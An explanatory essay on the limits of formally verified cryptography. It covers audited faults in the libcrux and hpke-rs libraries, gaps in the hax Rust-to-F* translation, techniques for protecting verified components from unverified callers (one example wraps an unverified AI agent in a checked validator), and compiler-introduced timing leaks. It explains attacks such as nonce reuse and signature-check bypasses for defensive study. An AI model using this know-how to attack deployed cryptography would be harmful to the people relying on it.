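GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) reports that the bug affected only version 0.0.3 and caused wrong SHA-3 results, wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Two machines with the same fault would presumably have agreed with each other, so tests on one platform could easily miss it. Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, later wrote that he had introduced the bug, and that the newer Arm machines he tested on never ran the fallback code. No proof covered that code. HACL*'s C stubs had failed in much the same way, on machines the project did not test.

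### Nine faults in unverified code

Kobeissi began reading Cryspen's code in January 2026 and published the first findings on 5 February. By June, Kobeissi had listed thirteen faults, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Eleven were new, and the other two appear to be the Arm fallback and a byte-order bug that caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum encryption.

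The fault with the highest severity rating was in a counter in hpke-rs. HPKE lets a sender encrypt many messages in one session with one key. Every message needs a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key, and HPKE derives it from a counter. The standard allows the counter to run up to about 2^96, but hpke-rs stored it in 32 bits. Its limit check compared the counter with a value no 32-bit number can reach. After 4,294,967,296 messages, the counter returned to 0 and the next message reused the first message's nonce.

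HPKE's ciphers XOR each message with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the nonce. Suppose messages m1 and m2 share a stream s. An eavesdropper who XORs the two ciphertexts gets:

(m1 XOR s) XOR (m2 XOR s) = m1 XOR m2

The stream cancels out, so anyone who knows one message can read the other. If the cipher is AES-GCM, the attacker can also recover the key that protects messages from tampering and forge new ones.

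When an addition overflows, Rust stops the program in a debug build, which developers use for testing, but silently wraps the number around in a release build, which they ship. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an entry in the Rust community's vulnerability database, rates the fault critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Few users can have come close to the limit, because a session sending 1,000 messages per second would take about 50 days to reach it. RustSec adds that programs using HPKE's one-message interface are unaffected. Since version 0.6.0, the counter has had 64 bits and can no longer wrap silently.

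Hpke-rs also left out a check that the standard requires. X25519, the key exchange based on Curve25519, takes one party's secret and the other's public key and returns a shared secret. For a few unusual public keys, the result is zero whatever the secret is. A correct X25519 function returns that zero, so the code that calls it must check for zero and stop. Hpke-rs didn't check, and derived its encryption keys from the zero. Someone who supplies a public key can normally work out the shared secret anyway, which limits what an attacker gains, but when the shared secret is zero, everyone else can work it out too.

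Several other faults were also in code that calls a correct function. Libcrux's AES-GCM decryption correctly returned an error for a corrupted message, but a wrapper turned the error into a crash. The correct error handling was on the next line, commented out. In Ed25519, a signature method, a wrapper fixed 5 of the seed's 256 bits before hashing it. This divides the number of possible keys by 32 but still leaves far too many to guess.

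Kobeissi also objects that libcrux accepts two forms of every ECDSA signature. Bitcoin's rules forbid the second form because it can confuse transaction records, but ordinary ECDSA allows it, so this is the weakest of the nine objections.

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026) describes two faults in how libcrux checked ML-DSA signatures. (Kobeissi's later texts call Cryspen "CE Labs".) An ML-DSA signature contains a list of numbers, and a verifier must reject the signature if any of them is too large. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit is 131,072 − 78, or 130,994. Libcrux doubled the first number, which raised the limit to 262,066. The signature format cannot hold anything above 131,072, so the check never rejected a signature. In the second fault, a loop compared the previous row's count with the maximum instead of the current row's, so it never checked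 the last row. Symbolic Software did not forge anyone's signature, but a malicious signer could use either fault to make signatures that libcrux accepts and other libraries reject. That could split a system whose members have to agree on which signatures are valid.

Four faults besides the thirteen concern Cryspen's TLS code. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reports that one adapter rejected about three quarters of valid signatures of a common type. Each signature contains two numbers, which had to be 32 bytes long for the adapter to accept them. The encoding adds a zero byte when a number's first bit is 1, which happens half the time, so both numbers fit in only a quarter of signatures. The adapter also dropped the tag that detects tampering in TLS 1.2. Bertie, a separate TLS 1.3 program that researchers have used in verification work, accepted any certificate whose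 key matched the signature and could crash on a malformed message.

The adapter's faults would have broken most real connections within minutes, so it probably had few real users. The faults are evidence about how carefully Cryspen tested its newer code, but only weak evidence about proofs.

### A specification that decompressed 0 to 832

ML-KEM shrinks some of its numbers before sending them. The originals range from 0 to 3,328, and compression replaces each with a value x of only d bits. Decompression recovers an approximation by calculating 3,329 × x / 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. Computers usually do this by adding half the divisor and then rounding down. The two formulas were:

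The standard: (3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d
Libcrux's specification: (3329x + 1664) / 2^d

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It belongs in the compression formula, which divides by 3,329, and someone evidently copied it from there. For d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives (0 + 1664)/2 = 832, whereas the standard gives (0 + 1)/2, which rounds down to 0. For x = 1, the specification gives 2,496 instead of 1,665.

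Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* states that the formulas disagree on every input at all five compression levels. They do at four levels, but at d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0.

The specification had a second error. For speed, ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a transformed representation, using a relative of the Fourier transform, and converts the product back before adding anything to it. The specification omitted this conversion for one of the two parts of an encrypted message, though it included it for the other part and, thirty lines later, for decryption. Both errors date from the file's first version, which Bhargavan wrote in August 2024.

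The Rust code that users ran was correct in both places. The blogger bshastry later compared five ML-KEM libraries, including libcrux's, about 181 million times and found no disagreement. The inputs were mostly random, so the test may have missed rare cases, but an error as large as 832 instead of 0 would have shown up at once.

Trying to complete the proof would have exposed both errors, although Symbolic Software argues that even a finished proof would only have established that the code matched the wrong mathematics. The code did not match it, and F* could not have proved that a function returning 0 equals one returning 832. The developers would then have looked for the reason. Running the specification on the standard's own test data would also have exposed the errors, which lasted about 18 months because nobody took either step.

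### How the build accepted a false lemma

F* lets developers admit a proof step, which means accepting it unchecked. This is useful during development, while other parts are unfinished. Libcrux's build files listed whole modules to admit, including the one connecting ML-KEM's encryption code to its specification, so neither specification error made the build fail. Libcrux's status document still listed that module as verified for correctness.

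The false lemma concerned a function that unpacks 12-bit numbers from a string of bytes. These numbers range from 0 to 4,095, but according to the lemma each one fits in a single bit. A developer had copied the lemma for 1-bit numbers and not changed the 1 to 12. The commit that added the false lemma dates from March 2025 and has the message "remove admit", because it replaced visible admitted steps with lemmas. The new lemma for 10-bit numbers was correct.

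Three settings together kept F* from checking the 12-bit lemma. Its module was on a list of slow modules, which the build admitted without proof unless someone switched on full checking. The custom procedure that should have proved the lemma accepted every goal when it ran in an admitted module. Symbolic Software found no automated job in the repository that switched on full checking. The status document listed the module as fully verified, but a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F* checks the types but skips the proofs.

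This is worse than an ordinary admitted step, which a reviewer can find by searching the file for "admit". Here the file contained what looked like a finished proof, and the instruction to skip it was in a different file.

The fourth fault was in the description of Intel's AVX2 instructions, which work on several numbers at once. A function meant to multiply x by y multiplied x by itself. The file also assumed, without proof, certain facts about the function, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero. With x = 3 and y = 0, the definition gives 9 but the assumed fact gives 0, and a proof tool can use this contradiction to prove any statement, true or false.

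Symbolic Software says this makes every proof about ML-DSA's AVX2 code worthless, but the damage is probably smaller. The developers had hidden the definition from the solver, which worked only from the listed facts, and those facts describe real multiplication correctly. A proof that used nothing else would still hold after someone corrected the one wrong letter, but nobody could be sure without rerunning the proofs. The shipped code was unaffected either way because it uses the processor's real instructions.

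### Cryspen's account

Bhargavan's article of 12 February describes libcrux as a young library with both verified and unverified code. He writes that the guarantees extend only to the verified modules, and that users must also trust the Rust compiler, Hax, F* and the system libraries. All of the library's parts have version numbers below 0.1, which marks them as pre-release, and Cryspen asks people to get in touch before using it in a product. Bhargavan acknowledges the Arm fallback and a bug in a wrapper around HACL* code, and writes that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software published the ML-KEM specification errors in reply to the article, so he could not have taken them into account.

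Bhargavan adds that the project reruns its proofs on every change and that nobody can merge code that fails. This is compatible with Symbolic Software's findings, because the check can pass while accepting the slow modules without proof.

The pre-release label is a reasonable answer to someone surprised that a new library has bugs, but a weaker one for Signal's users, whose messages failed to decrypt. Cryspen's descriptions of libcrux have also differed. In 2025 the README opened by calling it "a formally verified cryptographic library in Rust". The current README, Cryspen's *libcrux*, distinguishes between code from HACL*, Rust code that Hax covers, and code without proofs. It warns that the top-level functions around HACL* code may be unverified, and that nobody has verified that the compiled programs are free of timing leaks.

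Cryspen fixed the faults fairly quickly, including both ML-DSA checks on 4 March. Its *Security Policy* commits the company to publishing an advisory for every release with bug fixes from February 2026 onwards, and many have followed. RustSec's *Incorrect Output of Incremental Portable SHAKE API* (2026) describes an interface for SHAKE, a relative of SHA-3, that discarded the first block of long outputs. ML-KEM and ML-DSA did not use that interface. RustSec's *Panic in Standalone MAC Operations* (2026) describes a function that crashed on every call because of a wrong constant. Another advisory concerns a constant-time swap on Arm. Because the policy increases the number of advisories, that number can't show whether the code was getting better or worse.

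The two sides also quarrelled over disclosure. Kobeissi submitted four fixes publicly in early February. Symbolic Software says Cryspen closed them, called the disclosures irresponsible, blocked the company from its GitHub pages and then applied the fixes without credit. Cryspen asks researchers to report vulnerabilities privately and closes submissions that don't follow this policy. In its advisories for hpke-rs and libcrux, Cryspen names Kobeissi as the first to report several of the faults.

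Kobeissi has a commercial interest too. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and in May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs. That is a reason to be wary of how strongly the company words its findings, but the findings cite specific lines of public code, and Cryspen has changed many of those lines.

### Were the four faults inside the boundary?

Kobeissi counts all four specification and proof faults as inside the verification boundary. Strictly, the false lemma was outside it, because the build had never checked the lemma. The two ML-KEM specification errors were outside too, because F* had accepted the proofs that would have connected the specification to the code without checking them.

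Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), the README for the ML-KEM code, lists serialization and the generic high-level code as verified. Those three faults were therefore in code that Cryspen advertised as verified but that F* did not verify. Users had to read the build files to find this out.

In February, the build's list of verified modules had 27 entries. Nine were for AVX2, and these relied on the file with the wrong definition of multiplication. The error was therefore in the trusted computing base of proofs that the build did check, along with everything else that F* accepts without proof.

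None of the four faults made the shipped code return a wrong answer, and none shows that the code violated a theorem F* had checked. Bhargavan's sentence about "the verified code" is still true of these faults if that phrase means running code with a checked proof. But it misleads readers who assume that F* has checked everything the project's documents mark as verified, as most readers would.

Two faults reported later in the spring may be more awkward for Cryspen, because both are mistakes in low-level arithmetic, which the proofs were supposed to cover. In May, RustSec reported that the AVX2 code for verifying ML-DSA signatures mishandled an edge case and could accept an invalid signature under a maliciously generated key. A few days earlier, RustSec's *AVX2 Implementation Did Not Fully Reduce Intermediate Values* (2026) had described numbers that stayed larger than they should have, with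 no known way to cause harm through the public functions. The AVX2 arithmetic module was on the list of verified modules in February. Neither advisory states whether a checked proof covered the faulty code or, if one did, whether it showed that the results were correct or only that the code would not crash. If a proof did show that the results were correct, something it relied on must have been false.

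### Five kinds of failure, and Amazon's way of handling them

Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises how Kobeissi sorts the faults into five types.

| Type of failure | Example from Cryspen's libraries |
|---|---|
| The model of an instruction differs from what runs | The Arm fallback |
| Code calling a verified function omits a check or mishandles an error | The crash on a corrupted message |
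| The specification leaves out something that users need | Two valid forms of an ECDSA signature |
| Code joining verified parts gets an order or a variable wrong | The unchecked last row in ML-DSA |
| The specification or proof is wrong | Decompressing 0 to 832 |

The audit method has four steps and needs only a text editor and ordinary command-line tools. The auditor first maps the boundary of the verified code by searching the source for annotations that exclude parts of it from verification, and the build files for admitted modules. The auditor then compares the specification with the published standard, especially its constants, conversion steps and claimed value ranges. The third step is to confirm that the proofs reach the solver, and the fourth is to compare the public documentation with what the build does.

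The second step would have found the 1,664, and the third would have found the false lemma. Neither step takes much skill in writing proofs, so the method suits a company deciding whether to adopt a library. It helps much less with the other nine faults, because a map of the boundary shows where unverified code is, but someone still has to read and test that code in the usual way.

Kobeissi applied the same five types to Amazon's AWS-LC and found all five there too, but the two projects handled them differently. Amazon claims to verify only "portions of AWS libcrypto". It checks its proofs automatically whenever the code changes and keeps a machine-readable record of which functions it has verified on which processors. Amazon also tends to specify in its documents which property it has proved. For ML-DSA, as for ML-KEM, it lists the proofs of memory and type safety (193) separately from those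 that also cover correct results (27), so a reader of the list will not conclude that Amazon has proved the whole signature algorithm correct.

The comparison is about honesty and upkeep and can't show whose code has fewer bugs. AWS-LC's proofs for AES-GCM also contain an admitted step, and Rogers found eight vulnerabilities in the library's unverified parts. But Amazon's list of caveats let outsiders learn about the admitted step without an audit.

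Kobeissi recommends that other projects publish a machine-readable list of verified modules and properties, run slow proofs instead of skipping them, and make proof procedures fail when they cannot do a real check. The last change alone would have stopped the false lemma, and it would probably take very little work.

### What a Hax proof can miss

In April 2026, Kobeissi turned from the library to hax, the tool that translates its Rust code into F*. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines whether F* checks the same program that Rust runs. The translation has 35 stages, none of which has a proof, and hax's F* libraries take 113 operations as axioms. Kobeissi sorts the gaps into three classes: translation that changes the program's meaning, operations that F* accepts without a definition of what they do, and features that let a developer insert unproved facts.

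Kobeissi wrote five small programs to demonstrate them. All five compile, pass ordinary tests and go through Hax without a warning, and three also pass F*'s full check. Kobeissi did not find these programs in Cryspen's products.

The most convincing demonstration uses a command called `assume!`, which does nothing in Rust but adds a statement as a fact in F*. Code for Ed25519 sets a bit that it should clear, and an `assume!` on the next line states that the bit is clear. F* then has contradictory facts, so it will accept any claim about the rest of the function.

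The second program to pass involves overflow. Hax models addition as it works in a debug build, where overflow stops the program, but users run release builds, where addition wraps around. If a proof rules out overflow, the two builds behave identically. They differ when an unverified caller breaks the function's precondition and causes an overflow, because the release build then silently returns a wrong answer instead of crashing. This is the same problem as passing an unsorted array to binary search.

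The third concerns ChaCha20, a cipher that rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits. Hax's library gives F* no information about what a rotation does, and Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* warns that code rotating by 15, 11, 7 and 6 would also "verify". That is true if the developer proves only that the code doesn't crash. If the specification called for a rotation by 16, F* could not prove that a rotation by 15 gives the same result, so it would reject the faulty code. The missing information limits what F* can prove, but unlike `assume!`, it can't make F* accept false statements.

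The remaining two programs contain loops that repeat until a random value meets some condition, as ML-DSA does when it signs. F* requires evidence that such a loop ends. If the programmer supplies none, Hax inserts a counter that is always 0, and F* then has to prove that 0 is less than 0, so no proof about the loop can succeed. Both programs failed F*'s full check, though Kobeissi attributes that to an unrelated limitation of F*. The danger is that projects using Hax tend to admit modules with such loops. In ML-DSA, the loop keeps signatures from revealing the secret key, so admitting it leaves one of the most important parts of the algorithm unverified.

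In Kobeissi's tests, Hax also produced real proofs for loops with a fixed number of steps and arithmetic with stated limits, and F* rejected functions that broke their contracts. Fixing some of the remaining gaps would require a design closer to that of Aeneas, the tool Ho and colleagues used, which translates a later form of the Rust program. The loop counter needs a one-line fix, and Symbolic Software told Hax's maintainers about it before publishing.

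## How can a verified component be protected from the code around it?

Hpke-rs called a correct key-exchange function and then failed to check its result. The function's proof couldn't have prevented this, because the mistake was in the unverified code that called it. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who write proofs for a living and analysed 29 of the interviews. Eight of the 29 described the interface with unverified components as a major challenge. The interview script had no question about it, so more of them may well have had the same trouble.

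A component's proof depends on assumptions about both the code that calls the component and the code that the component calls. Either can fail long after the proof is finished. Brugger and colleagues point out that verification tools can't detect when a change to unverified code breaks a proof's assumptions, so teams mostly rely on reviews and tests.

### A guarantee that holds for every caller

Consider a verified component P that holds a secret key and signs messages for the program around it. Researchers call the surrounding program the context, C, and write C[P] for the two linked together. Let π be the property that the key never leaves the component. An ordinary proof establishes this:

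For every C that keeps P's preconditions, C[P] satisfies π.

P is robustly safe if a stronger statement is true:

For every C, C[P] satisfies π.

Robust safety covers contexts that are buggy, compromised or written by an attacker, so nobody has to inspect them. But if C can be any machine code running in the same memory as P, it can read the key regardless of what has been proved about P's source code. In practice, "every C" means every context that obeys certain rules, which something such as a programming language or a processor has to enforce.

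Compilation can undo this enforcement. A language may keep a variable private, but the compiled program may run beside code from another language that ignores the restriction. A secure compiler guarantees that attackers can do nothing to the compiled program that they couldn't already do to the source program. One very strong version, called robust relational hyperproperty preservation, requires that for every context C′ in the target language there is a context C in the source language such that, for every program P:

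C′[compiled P] behaves exactly like C[P]

Suppose someone has proved that no source-language context can extract the key from P. If a target-language context could extract it from the compiled program, some source-language context could also extract it from P, which contradicts the proof. The criterion also preserves properties that compare several runs, such as an attacker's inability to tell apart two runs with different secrets.

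### Checks where control crosses the boundary

*Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** (Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues, 2023) shows how to protect a limited kind of verified program from unverified code. Its system, SCIO\*, turns the verified program's assumptions about other code into run-time checks, and F\* proves that the checks are sufficient.

The main example is a small web server, verified to respond to every request. The server passes each request to an unverified handler. The server's proof assumes that the handler reports success only if it has answered the client, that it sends at most one response, in a valid format, and that it opens files only in one folder.

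SCIO* adds checks, called contracts, at the points where control passes from the handler to the server. One hostile handler immediately reports success without writing anything to the client. A contract detects this when the handler returns and turns the success into an error. The server then sends the client an error message, so the request still gets a response. Another hostile handler tries to send the text "hello", which isn't a valid web response, and the contract on the server's send function rejects it.

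SCIO* also has a reference monitor, which checks each of the handler's input and output operations before it happens. A check on return would be too late to enforce the rule about files, because by then the handler could have read a password file and sent it to an attacker. The monitor lets the handler open files only in the permitted folder, and read and close only files it opened itself. The handler can't write anything directly, so it has to call the server's send function to answer a client.

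The resulting theorem is a case of robust safety. The compiled server responds to every request, whatever the handler does within the rules of its language. The server needs no checks when it passes control to the handler, because its proof covers what it sends. The monitor can store less than a full history of operations. For the web server, it keeps two lists of open files and connections and one yes-or-no value, and F* proves that this is enough.

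Not every assumption has a cheap check, as the example of binary search on an unsorted array showed. SCIO* also has limits of its own:

- The handler has to be written in a small subset of F* and has to finish running.
- The last step, which translates everything to the language OCaml so that it can run, has no security proof.
- A failed check returns an error instead of stopping the program, and an attacker may learn something about the program's secrets from which calls fail.
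- The guarantee is weaker if the unverified program starts first and calls the verified component as a library. The theorem then guarantees only that the whole program keeps to the monitor's policy.

The last limit matters for the signing component, because programs normally call cryptography as a library.

SCIO* deals only with input and output, but programs also share memory. If a verified program gives unverified code a reference to some of its data, that code may change the data later. Some earlier systems check or restore the verified program's private data after every call into unverified code, which takes time. *SecRef* (2025) describes a way to avoid this for data the program has never shared, by tracking which references the program has made shareable. Once a reference is shareable, it stays shareable. As with SCIO*, the theorem about arbitrary unverified code applies when the verified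 program starts first.

*Misquoted No More* (Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues, 2026) proves that part of the translation out of F* is secure too. Its example is a verified wrapper around an unverified AI agent. The wrapper reads a file, lets the agent work on it, reads it again and reports success only if a validation function accepts the result. The theorem guarantees that, for any agent, reported success means the contents last read passed validation. It does not cover what the agent did to other files.

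The example is far from a real AI agent. The agent has to be a well-typed program in a small language in which every program terminates, and the validation function in the demonstration only checks that the file now contains the text of the task. The proof was apparently less of an obstacle. The AI model Claude wrote about 80 of its more than 900 definitions and lemmas, some with proofs over 200 lines long.

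### Separate memory

Contracts work only if the surrounding code can't bypass them. C code can bypass them because it can read and write any address in its process, so the processor or a sandbox has to restrict which memory it can reach.

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. The idea is the same as in seL4, but a CHERI capability can cover a region as small as a single array. It contains an address, the limits of the region and a set of permissions. A hidden tag marks it as valid, and the processor clears the tag if a program tries to overwrite the capability's bits. Programs therefore can't forge a pointer to another component's data. The signing component can give its caller a sealed capability, which lets the caller enter the component's code at a fixed point but not read its key.

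CHERI capabilities let the component and its caller share a process without sharing all their memory. Each capability takes 128 bits instead of 64. Developers have to recompile their software and sometimes change it, and they need a processor with CHERI support, such as Arm's Morello prototype. The guarantee depends on the hardware, and on the start-up code giving each part only the capabilities it should have.

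WebAssembly is a format for compiled code that browsers and servers run in a sandbox, without special hardware. The software that runs a module lets it use only the memory it has been given and call only the functions that its host supplies. *Reasoning about External Calls* cites a proof by Rao and colleagues that hostile code can affect other WebAssembly modules only through the functions they export. The sandbox usually makes code somewhat slower, and it adds the WebAssembly compiler or interpreter to the trusted computing base.

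WebAssembly protects the host from the module, but the host can still read the module's memory. If a compromised program runs the signing component in a sandbox, this doesn't protect the key from that program. The untrusted code has to run in the sandbox instead, or both parts have to run as separate modules under a trusted host.

Ordinary operating-system processes can also keep components' memory separate. In *The Secrets Must Not Flow*, Arquint, Kishor and colleagues (2025) rejected this approach for a large Go program because it would have required heavy restructuring and a separate copy of Go's runtime and standard library for each process.

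Separation alone doesn't check what a caller sends through the permitted entry point. If the signing component has a precondition on the length of a message, a caller can still break it, and any damage happens inside the memory that holds the key. Separation and proofs therefore work best together. The SCIO* paper by Andrici and colleagues mentions two earlier projects that combined them, one using hardware-protected modules to protect verified code and the other using capabilities that programs can't copy. Both projects proved that attackers can't distinguish two compiled programs unless they could already distinguish the source programs.

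### A proved core inside 100,000 lines of Go

Thirteen of the people in the interview study favoured combining proofs with less laborious methods, such as testing or automatic analysis, or had already done so. Diodon, a method by Arquint and colleagues, combines them by dividing a program into a Core, which carries out a security protocol, and an Application, which is the rest of the code. People prove the Core correct with a verification tool, and automatic tools check that the Application can't invalidate the proof.

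Their main case study is the AWS Systems Manager Agent, a program of more than 100,000 lines that Amazon's customers use to manage servers. Part of it sets up encrypted remote sessions. The team wanted to prove that an attacker on the network can't learn the session keys, and that both ends agree on the keys and on each other's identity.

The team first modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that checks protocols against an attacker who can read, block, replay and alter every message but can't break the cryptography. They then used the Gobra verifier to prove that the Core sends only messages the model allows.

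This leaves the Application, which also writes files and sends data over the network. An automatic taint analysis tracks secrets through the whole program from where they first appear, and raises an alarm if one could influence any output operation that isn't part of the protocol. If no secret can, those outputs contain only data that the attacker could have produced alone. Tamarin's proof already covers everything the attacker can send, so these outputs can't invalidate the proof.

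Further analyses check that the Application meets the Core's preconditions. For example, it must not pass the same block of memory as two arguments, or let another thread use that memory during the call. The tools can check conditions of this kind automatically, but not conditions on values, such as the length of an array, so Diodon doesn't allow value conditions as preconditions. The Application must also call the Core's functions in a certain order, which the team enforced with a small runtime check that compares one value with "nil" (no object) and one integer with the expected state.

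| Step | Tool | Work | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the protocol | Tamarin | Under 2 person-months | 3.2 minutes |
| Proof about the Core | Gobra | Under 3 person-months | 1.3 minutes |
| No secrets in other outputs | Argot | Under half a person-month | 0.6 minutes |
| Application keeps the Core's preconditions | Argot | Under 1.5 person-months | 2.5 minutes |

The Core has 750 lines of Go, less than 1% of the program. It needed 3,825 lines of specifications and proof annotations, about five for each line of code, and Tamarin generated 1,064 of them. The Core took less than three person-months, which is the figure in the paper's summary, and the four steps together took up to seven person-months.

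The team found two real faults, both in unreleased versions. In one, the protocol's signatures left out the intended recipient's identity, so an attacker between the two ends could impersonate them. In the other, two threads in the Core could access the same data at the same time. The team also planted faults to test the method. The taint analysis raised an alarm when they logged the Core's internal state, and Gobra rejected code that sent a secret key unencrypted.

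The result for Amazon's agent is strong evidence but not a complete proof. Diodon has eight conditions for the Application, and the team left one unchecked because their tool wasn't precise enough. That condition is that the Application never calls the Core from inside a function that the Core has called. Some other checks raised alarms that the team judged false after reading the code. The team also configured the taint analysis to ignore secrets that pass between threads, because these would always have caused an error. The method also assumes that the Application has no data races and doesn't misuse features such as direct memory access and calls to C. A second, much smaller case study has a Core of 178 lines, and all its checks finish in about half a minute.

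Diodon doesn't provide robust safety, because it analyses one particular Application. The analysis doesn't cover an attacker who gets new code into the running program. But the automatic checks on the Application take only about three minutes, so developers can rerun them after every change. That would catch many of the broken assumptions that Brugger and colleagues say verification tools miss.

### Linking modules that have their own proofs

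A proof about the component can sometimes cover unknown code without runtime checks or an analysis of that code. *Reasoning about External Calls* presents a logic for such proofs, with an online shop as the example. The shop's code calls the buyer's "pay" function and passes it the shop's account. Anyone with access to the account can pay money in, but taking money out also requires the account's key. Because the buyer's code is unknown, the proof must show that no such code could empty the account.

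The logic proves that the balance can't fall during the call if the buyer's code has no way to reach the key beforehand, directly or through other objects, and if the shop's module never gives a key to outside code.

The proof has to cover the whole module, because a function that is safe on its own can be unsafe when combined with another. In every version of the example, the withdrawal function checks the key. One version also has a function that lets anyone replace the key, so a buyer could create a new key, install it and withdraw 1,000. That version doesn't meet the specification, but one that requires the old key before accepting a new one does.

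This provides robust safety without adding running time, but the language has to keep private data private and prevent programs from forging references. If the shop's module ran beside C code in the same memory, the C code could overwrite the balance directly. The logic also covers only a small language without concurrency.

If both sides have proofs, the proofs must still be compatible after compilation. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a hash map, a table for looking up values by key. Its array is written in C and its linked lists in Owlang, a small language modelled on Rust. The two parts call each other, so the assume-guarantee rule applies again, this time across two languages. The Owlang part divides the key by the array's size and uses the remainder as a position in the array.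 The C part has to supply a size other than zero, or the division fails, and the Owlang part has to return a position smaller than the size, or the C part will read past the end of the array.

A whole program is usually called safe if it can never reach a stuck state, such as one where it is about to divide by zero. This definition doesn't work well for a single module, because the states it can reach after calling another module depend on what the other module does. Wu and colleagues' alternative, open safety, gives each module an invariant, a condition on its state. From any state that meets the invariant, the module must finish properly, call another module or take another step, and the invariant must still hold after each step. After an outside call, the module relies only on the agreed conditions for the reply.

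Modules with different invariants can be linked if their agreed conditions match. The team proved that CompCertO, an extension of CompCert for separately compiled modules, preserves open safety down to assembly code. They used this result to prove that the hash map's linked assembly code never gets stuck.

Checking a program only for memory errors isn't enough, because a compiler can introduce them if the program has other errors. Owlang's compiler, like Rust's, rules out errors such as using memory after the program has released it, but not division by zero. Suppose a C program divides by zero and then writes through an uninitialised pointer. The source program has no memory error, because it fails at the division and never reaches the write. But a C compiler may remove the division, since C doesn't define the result of dividing by zero, and the compiled program then performs the bad write.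 Wu and colleagues therefore also require proofs that rule out the errors Owlang's compiler doesn't.

Open safety requires a proof or check for every linked module, so it doesn't protect a component from code that an attacker controls. It suits a team that has the source code for all the parts and the resources to verify them.

### What a compromised caller can still do

Suppose a company's accounting program uses the signing component to sign payment orders, and an attacker has taken over that program or inserted malicious code into it. The component's precondition is that an order has at most 1,000 bytes. The table shows what the attacker can try and how much runtime checks, separate memory and a Diodon-style analysis would help.

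| Attack | Runtime checks | Separate memory | Proved core and analysed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an order of 5,000 bytes | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped only if the component checks the length itself |
| Read the key from memory | Stopped if the language hides it | Stopped | Found if the code was analysed |
| Print the component's internal state to a log | Stopped only if the monitor forbids the write | Stopped | Found if the code was analysed |
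| Measure how long signing takes | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Request a signature on a fraudulent order | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

A monitor like SCIO*'s can block a write to a log, but if the policy allows the write, the monitor has no general way to detect a key in the text, especially an encoded or encrypted one. Separate memory is better here because the printing code can't read the key. Separate memory combined with a length check covers the first three attacks in every case, which no single column does.

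Timing needs its own defence, such as constant-time code. Tamarin's attacker can't measure time, so a proof in Tamarin doesn't rule out timing leaks.

The fraudulent order is the hardest to stop. The accounting program is allowed to request signatures, and the attacker uses it to request one on a payment of 10,000 to the attacker's own account. The order is short enough, the key stays secret and the signature is correct. The component has no information showing that the company never wanted to make this payment. As in the KelpDAO theft, a stricter policy could limit the damage, such as by refusing large payments or requiring a second approval from a different machine, but the attacker could still request any payment the policy allows.

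Amazon's agent has the same weak point. Its long-term signing keys are in a separate Amazon service, and the agent sends data there to be signed. Arquint and colleagues assume that only the Core uses those keys. If another part of the agent requested a signature on an attacker's data, it could undermine the key exchange without access to a secret key. The taint analysis would probably not detect this, because the request needn't contain any secrets.

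## How do builds, configuration and operators weaken a correct component?

Runtime checks and separate memory protect a component from the program that calls it. They don't help if a compiler undoes one of its protections, if an engineer switches on a feature the proof doesn't cover, or if an authorised person gives it a bad instruction.

### A compiler that put the branch back

F* prevents HACL*'s source code from branching on a secret, but the compiled program can still do so. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of the compilers GCC and LLVM. They ran each algorithm eight times, varying the secret key and keeping all other randomness fixed, and recorded the instructions it executed and the memory addresses it used. If either differed between two keys, the program was leaking information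 about the key.

One leak was in HACL*'s code for P-256, an elliptic curve that programs use for key exchange and signatures. The function copies either x or y into a result r, depending on a secret condition. It first turns the condition into a mask of all zeros or all ones, then calculates:

r = (y AND mask) OR (x AND NOT mask)

The source code does the same work in both cases, but some versions of LLVM simplify this formula to a plain choice between two values. For RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors, LLVM 13 to 15 turned the choice into branches at every optimisation setting except "none". For ARMv7 and MIPS processors, LLVM 14 and 15, when set to make programs small, produced code that reads only the chosen number. An attacker who can observe the processor's cache may be able to tell which number the program read.

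Even a compiler proven to preserve results could make this change, because the compiled function still returns the right number. Schneider and colleagues cite a version of CompCert that also keeps constant-time code constant-time, but few projects use such compilers because they support fewer processors and produce slower code.

Of the 5,716 compiled libraries in the study, 7.5% had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4% had at least one memory access that did. The leaks came from five of the eight libraries. In HACL*, the team found them in P-256 and RSA, but not in Curve25519 or ChaCha20-Poly1305, which were the first HACL* algorithms in Firefox. Leaks were rarer on 64-bit x86 and 64-bit Arm, which most computers and phones use. The team did not test whether an attacker could recover a key from any of the leaks. However, eight runs per algorithm can easily miss a leak that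 affects only a few keys.

Small changes to constant-time source code or its compiler can make the compiled code leak. A similar formula in a widely copied implementation of Poly1305 compiled safely everywhere, but small edits that looked harmless, such as moving the formula into its own function, brought the leaks back. LLVM also began simplifying masks much more aggressively in version 12, so a library could lose its protection through a compiler update even though its source code and proofs stayed the same.

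### One register, 24 undefined bits

Programmers can write a sensitive function in assembly so that the compiler does not alter it. Libcrux does this for its constant-time swap on 64-bit Arm processors, and a fault in that assembly led to an advisory in May 2026.

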